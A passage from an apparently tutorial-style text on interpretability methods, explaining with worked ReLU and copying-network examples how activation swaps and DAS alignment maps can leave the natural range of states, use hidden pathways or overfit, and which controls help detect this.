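Inserting the "same" judgement from a run with faces into a run with arrows combines two pieces of activity that may never have occurred together. If the network then gives the predicted answer, it may have used its ordinary comparison, or it may have used connections that play no part when it processes natural inputs. The output would look the same in both cases, which is the main objection to inferring symbolic structure from interventions.

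### How a swap leaves the natural range

In their 2025 paper on what they call divergent representations, Grant and colleagues use simple geometry to show why swaps create off-distribution states. Suppose a layer has two units, and natural inputs produce states anywhere within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). Take (1, 0) as the source and (0, 1) as the target, both on the edge. Replacing the target's first value with the source's gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, at a distance of √2, or about 1.41, from the centre. Natural inputs can produce a value of 1 in either unit, but never in both at once.

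Rotating the axes, as DAS does, doesn't help here because a rotated circle is the same circle. Grant and colleagues prove that every possible swap stays inside the set of states the network naturally produces only if that set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. In two dimensions, a convex set must be a rectangle with its sides parallel to the axes to meet this condition.

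In a program with separate variables, a programmer can combine any count with either phase. A network's states often don't cover every combination of values. For example, the number of tokens read and the number of D tokens rise together in training, so plotting one against the other gives a narrow diagonal band instead of a rectangle.

The researchers also tested three common methods on Llama language models: a version of DAS, adding the average difference between two conditions, and rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder (a network that re-describes activations using a few active features). They compared natural and edited states by earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points in one cloud would have to move to match the other. All three methods produced states measurably different from natural ones, though this alone doesn't make the conclusions drawn from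 them wrong.

### A right answer from a silent unit

A small example in the same paper shows how a successful edit can mislead. The network takes four values and passes them to three ReLU units:

$$
\begin{aligned}
a_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)\\
a_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)\\
a_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)
\end{aligned}
$$

The network answers A if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state.

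| State | Values | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Edited B, case 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Edited B, case 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

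Both edits give the expected answer. In case 1, the whole score comes from the third unit, which is inactive on all four natural states. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway, meaning any unit, direction or group of units that is inactive on natural inputs but influences the output after an edit. In case 2, the score comes from the first unit, which also responds to a natural A. Natural inputs never produce this edited state either, so an edit can leave the natural range without using a hidden pathway.

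As a check, the researchers move the edited state from case 1 to the nearest point between the two natural A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). There, all three units give 0 and the answer returns to B. They take this as confirmation that leaving the natural states caused the original effect. But the edited state from case 2 moves to the same point and also reverts to B, even though that edit used an ordinary unit. The network doesn't classify this point as A although it is the average of the two natural A states, so a state between natural states isn't necessarily one the network handles normally.

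An edit can also look safe in one context and change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, which becomes more likely as a separate context value rises. The hidden unit also adds to the score for C. After the edit in case 1, the network answers A when the context value is below 0.75 and C when it is above. On natural states, the network answers C only when the value exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tested only low context values would miss this difference and report that the edit had worked.

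### When the departure matters

Some departures make no difference to what the network does next. Suppose the next layer multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the edit adds an unwanted vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$. Then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

so everything computed from that product stays the same. A departure can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a variable. For example, a network could represent "reading" by any negative number and "responding" by any positive one, with the size of the number drifting as the count rises. A swap could then pair a large count with a phase value that normally accompanies a small one. The pair would be new, but the sign would still be right.

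Whether a departure misleads depends on the claim. In the ReLU example, adding the vector does make the network answer A, but this doesn't show that the network normally distinguishes A from B in this way. Even a vector with $Wv = 0$ could mislead someone studying individual connections, because it changes the separate products in the multiplication but not their sums. An experimenter might also add such a vector on purpose to confirm that a direction has no effect.

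If swapping a direction makes a counting network produce five responses instead of three, the experimenter can control the number of responses. To conclude that the network itself uses this direction to count, we also need evidence that the edit worked through the pathway the network uses when it counts without intervention.

### Keeping edits close to natural states

Grant and colleagues try to reduce the problem by changing how DAS fits its alignment map. Suppose a swap should leave the network reading with a count of five. The experimenter averages natural states that have those values, and penalises the map for producing an edited state far from the average:

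$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - \bar{h}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, \bar{h})\right)$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the edited state, $\bar{h}$ is the average, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}}$ is the usual objective based on the network's answers, and $\epsilon$ sets the penalty's strength. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a weak penalty made the edited states more natural without lowering IIA.

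The clearest results come from an artificial task in which the researchers built vectors with two meaningful values, one with two levels and the other with five, and added 16 dimensions of noise. They trained a small network to recognise the ten resulting classes, and fitted alignment maps with either the usual objective or a version of the penalty alone. The penalty reduced the earth mover's distance along the meaningful directions from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy, measured by IIA, was 0.997 with the usual objective and 0.9988 with the penalty.

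The transfer test used two groups of four classes, one closely spaced and one widely spaced. A separate network was trained on each group, and each map was tried on the other group. Maps fitted with the penalty transferred better. Across 30 fitted maps, those with a larger departure in training tended to have a lower IIA on the other group ($R^2 = 0.73$). An increase of 0.1 in that distance predicted a drop of about 0.034 in IIA. But the 30 maps came from three objectives, so other differences between the objectives may explain part of this relationship.

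Grant and colleagues acknowledge that smaller departures reduce the risk of hidden pathways but don't eliminate it. Averaging can also cause problems. In the ReLU example, the penalty would pull edits towards the average A state, which the network classifies as B. The method also needs natural states to average, and none exist for a D count of twelve after three tokens, the sort of combination that would test a general rule.

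### Directions that work only when someone edits them

Even a search for the best direction can find one that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies a number $x$. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, since it is always 0. Only the third carries $x$ from input to output.

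If the target has $x = 1$ and the source has $x = 5$, the source's state is 4 higher in the first unit and the same in the second. A swap along the direction halfway between these two units transfers only the component of the difference along that direction, which adds 2 to each unit. The target's state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the experimenter had changed $x$ itself to 5. The information about the source came from the disconnected first unit, but the output changed through the dormant second unit, while the third unit still held 1.

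The same can happen in language models. Makelov and colleagues studied GPT-2 on a task where the right answer is the name that appears only once, and looked for the variable that records whether that name came first or second. They used DAS to find one direction in a feed-forward block that contributes little to the task, according to earlier research, and another in the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much of the right name's scoring advantage over the wrong name each edit removed. Above 100%, the wrong name scores higher on average.

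| Part swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the block depended heavily on its disconnected part, and swapping the whole block slightly increased the preference for the right name. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones, which is good evidence that such a direction needn't reflect anything the block has learned. The direction in the residual stream lost little of its effect without its disconnected part, so DAS can also find a variable that the model uses.

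Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how networks distribute information, and argue that the test for illusions also rejects good directions. In the copying network, for example, the third unit is the accepted location of the number. Removing the part of its direction that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping from 1 to 5 along this remainder gives an output of only 1.8, so the direction loses 80% of its effect.

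This result depends on how one treats the remainder. Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction of length 1. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the swap gives a hidden state of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, with no loss, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger. The test still doesn't work here, because removing the disconnected part of the misleading direction leaves the same line, so that direction also passes after rescaling. A network with one output depends on only one direction in its hidden layer, so this example can't distinguish good directions from bad ones. GPT-2's block has 768 outputs, so the test is less limited there.

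Wu and colleagues also object that a search has failed to find the variable if the resulting edit changes only 4.2% of answers. Their own search gave similar results, with an IIA of about 4% in the block and 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the shift in preference, since several small shifts could together change an answer. But this measure can exaggerate an edit's importance. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the edit removes about half the preference without changing the model's answer.

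Makelov and colleagues found similar directions for facts, such as one that made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues reply that a direction fitted to a single pair of facts may work only for that pair, and that researchers should fit it on many examples and test it on others. This criticism doesn't apply to the task with names, where the test used new names and sentence templates.

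Both sides therefore have similar evidence about where GPT-2 stores the position, and they mostly disagree about what to call the direction in the block. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, which information can't bypass. The state of a recurrent network is also a bottleneck, so the problem is less likely in the counting networks. However, the copying network's hidden layer is a bottleneck too, and it still contains a misleading direction.

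### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

The alignment map can itself do the work that an experimenter attributes to the network. The proof by Sutter and colleagues that arbitrary maps can align any network with any algorithm rests on five assumptions:

- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with finite texts.
- Every layer gives different inputs different states.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
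- The steps of the algorithm fit into the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest how this is possible. If every input has its own state, the map can identify the input from the state and calculate the algorithm's variables. After a swap, it can translate the new variables into whichever state produces the required output, even if the network itself has no such variables.

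Experiments with untrained networks go further than the theorem, because these networks don't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues used invertible neural networks as maps. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, a randomly initialised network reached an IIA above 80% with the most complex map. On the task with names, untrained Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters had an IIA close to 100% at every size, although only the two larger sizes learned the task when trained.

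The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored nearly perfectly before, during and after that, so its score couldn't be used to tell what the model had learned. The IIA of a linear map roughly followed the model's own accuracy. In the pairs task, linear maps also showed that the equality variables became harder to control in the third layer, but this difference disappeared with the non-linear maps.

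Restricting the map to rotations avoids the worst of this problem, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. Real networks may store some variables in curved arrangements that a linear map can't capture. Linear maps can also be too flexible, as when they matched counting networks to two different programs.

One reply is to test whether the map generalises. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. Sutter and colleagues' learned maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but the IIA was low when they used different names for fitting and testing. Testing only on new examples is therefore a weak check. It is much better to test on new values of the variables, such as counts left out of the fitting.

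### Separating a missing rule from an unnatural state

A general rule should work for any values of its variables, so edits outside the natural range test the rule more strongly than edits inside that range. They are also more likely to disrupt the network for unrelated reasons. Suppose an experimenter sets the count to 25 in a network trained on 1 to 20 items, and the network produces 22 responses. The network may have no rule for counts above 20, or the edited state may differ from the one it would reach by reading 25 items.

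Giving the same network 25 items as input helps to decide between these explanations.

| 25 items as input | Count set to 25 | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The network can count to 25, though the edit may have used a hidden pathway |
| Right | Wrong | The edit missed part of the count or disrupted the state, or the network keeps no running count |
| Wrong | Right | The network can respond to a count of 25 but doesn't reach it correctly by reading |
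| Wrong | Wrong | The network may have no rule at this size, or the two failures may have separate causes |

This comparison isn't possible for combinations that no input can produce, such as unreachable Othello boards. A success there is impressive, but a failure is hard to interpret. Other controls can narrow down the cause:

- **Swap in the same value from another run.** If an edit has no effect, add a positive control.
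- **Look for newly active units.** The experimenter can measure how far edited states lie from natural ones and check for units that are silent on every natural input.
- **Test the departure by itself.** Grant and colleagues propose estimating the part of an edited state that lies outside the nearby natural states, then adding that part to many natural states. If the outputs change, the departure isn't harmless.
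- **Vary the context.** An edit that works in one context may produce a different answer in another.
- **Swap the whole component.** If one direction changes the answer but the whole component doesn't, the direction may depend on a pathway that is normally inactive.
- **Fit the same kind of map to an untrained network.** A high score there means that the map is too flexible for its score to be evidence of learning.

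An experimenter could also compare the edit to 25 with edits to counts between 1 and 20 that produce states equally far from natural ones. If only the edit to 25 fails, the unnatural state alone is a poor explanation, and a limit on the network's rule becomes more likely. If they all fail, the failure at 25 is weak evidence about the rule.
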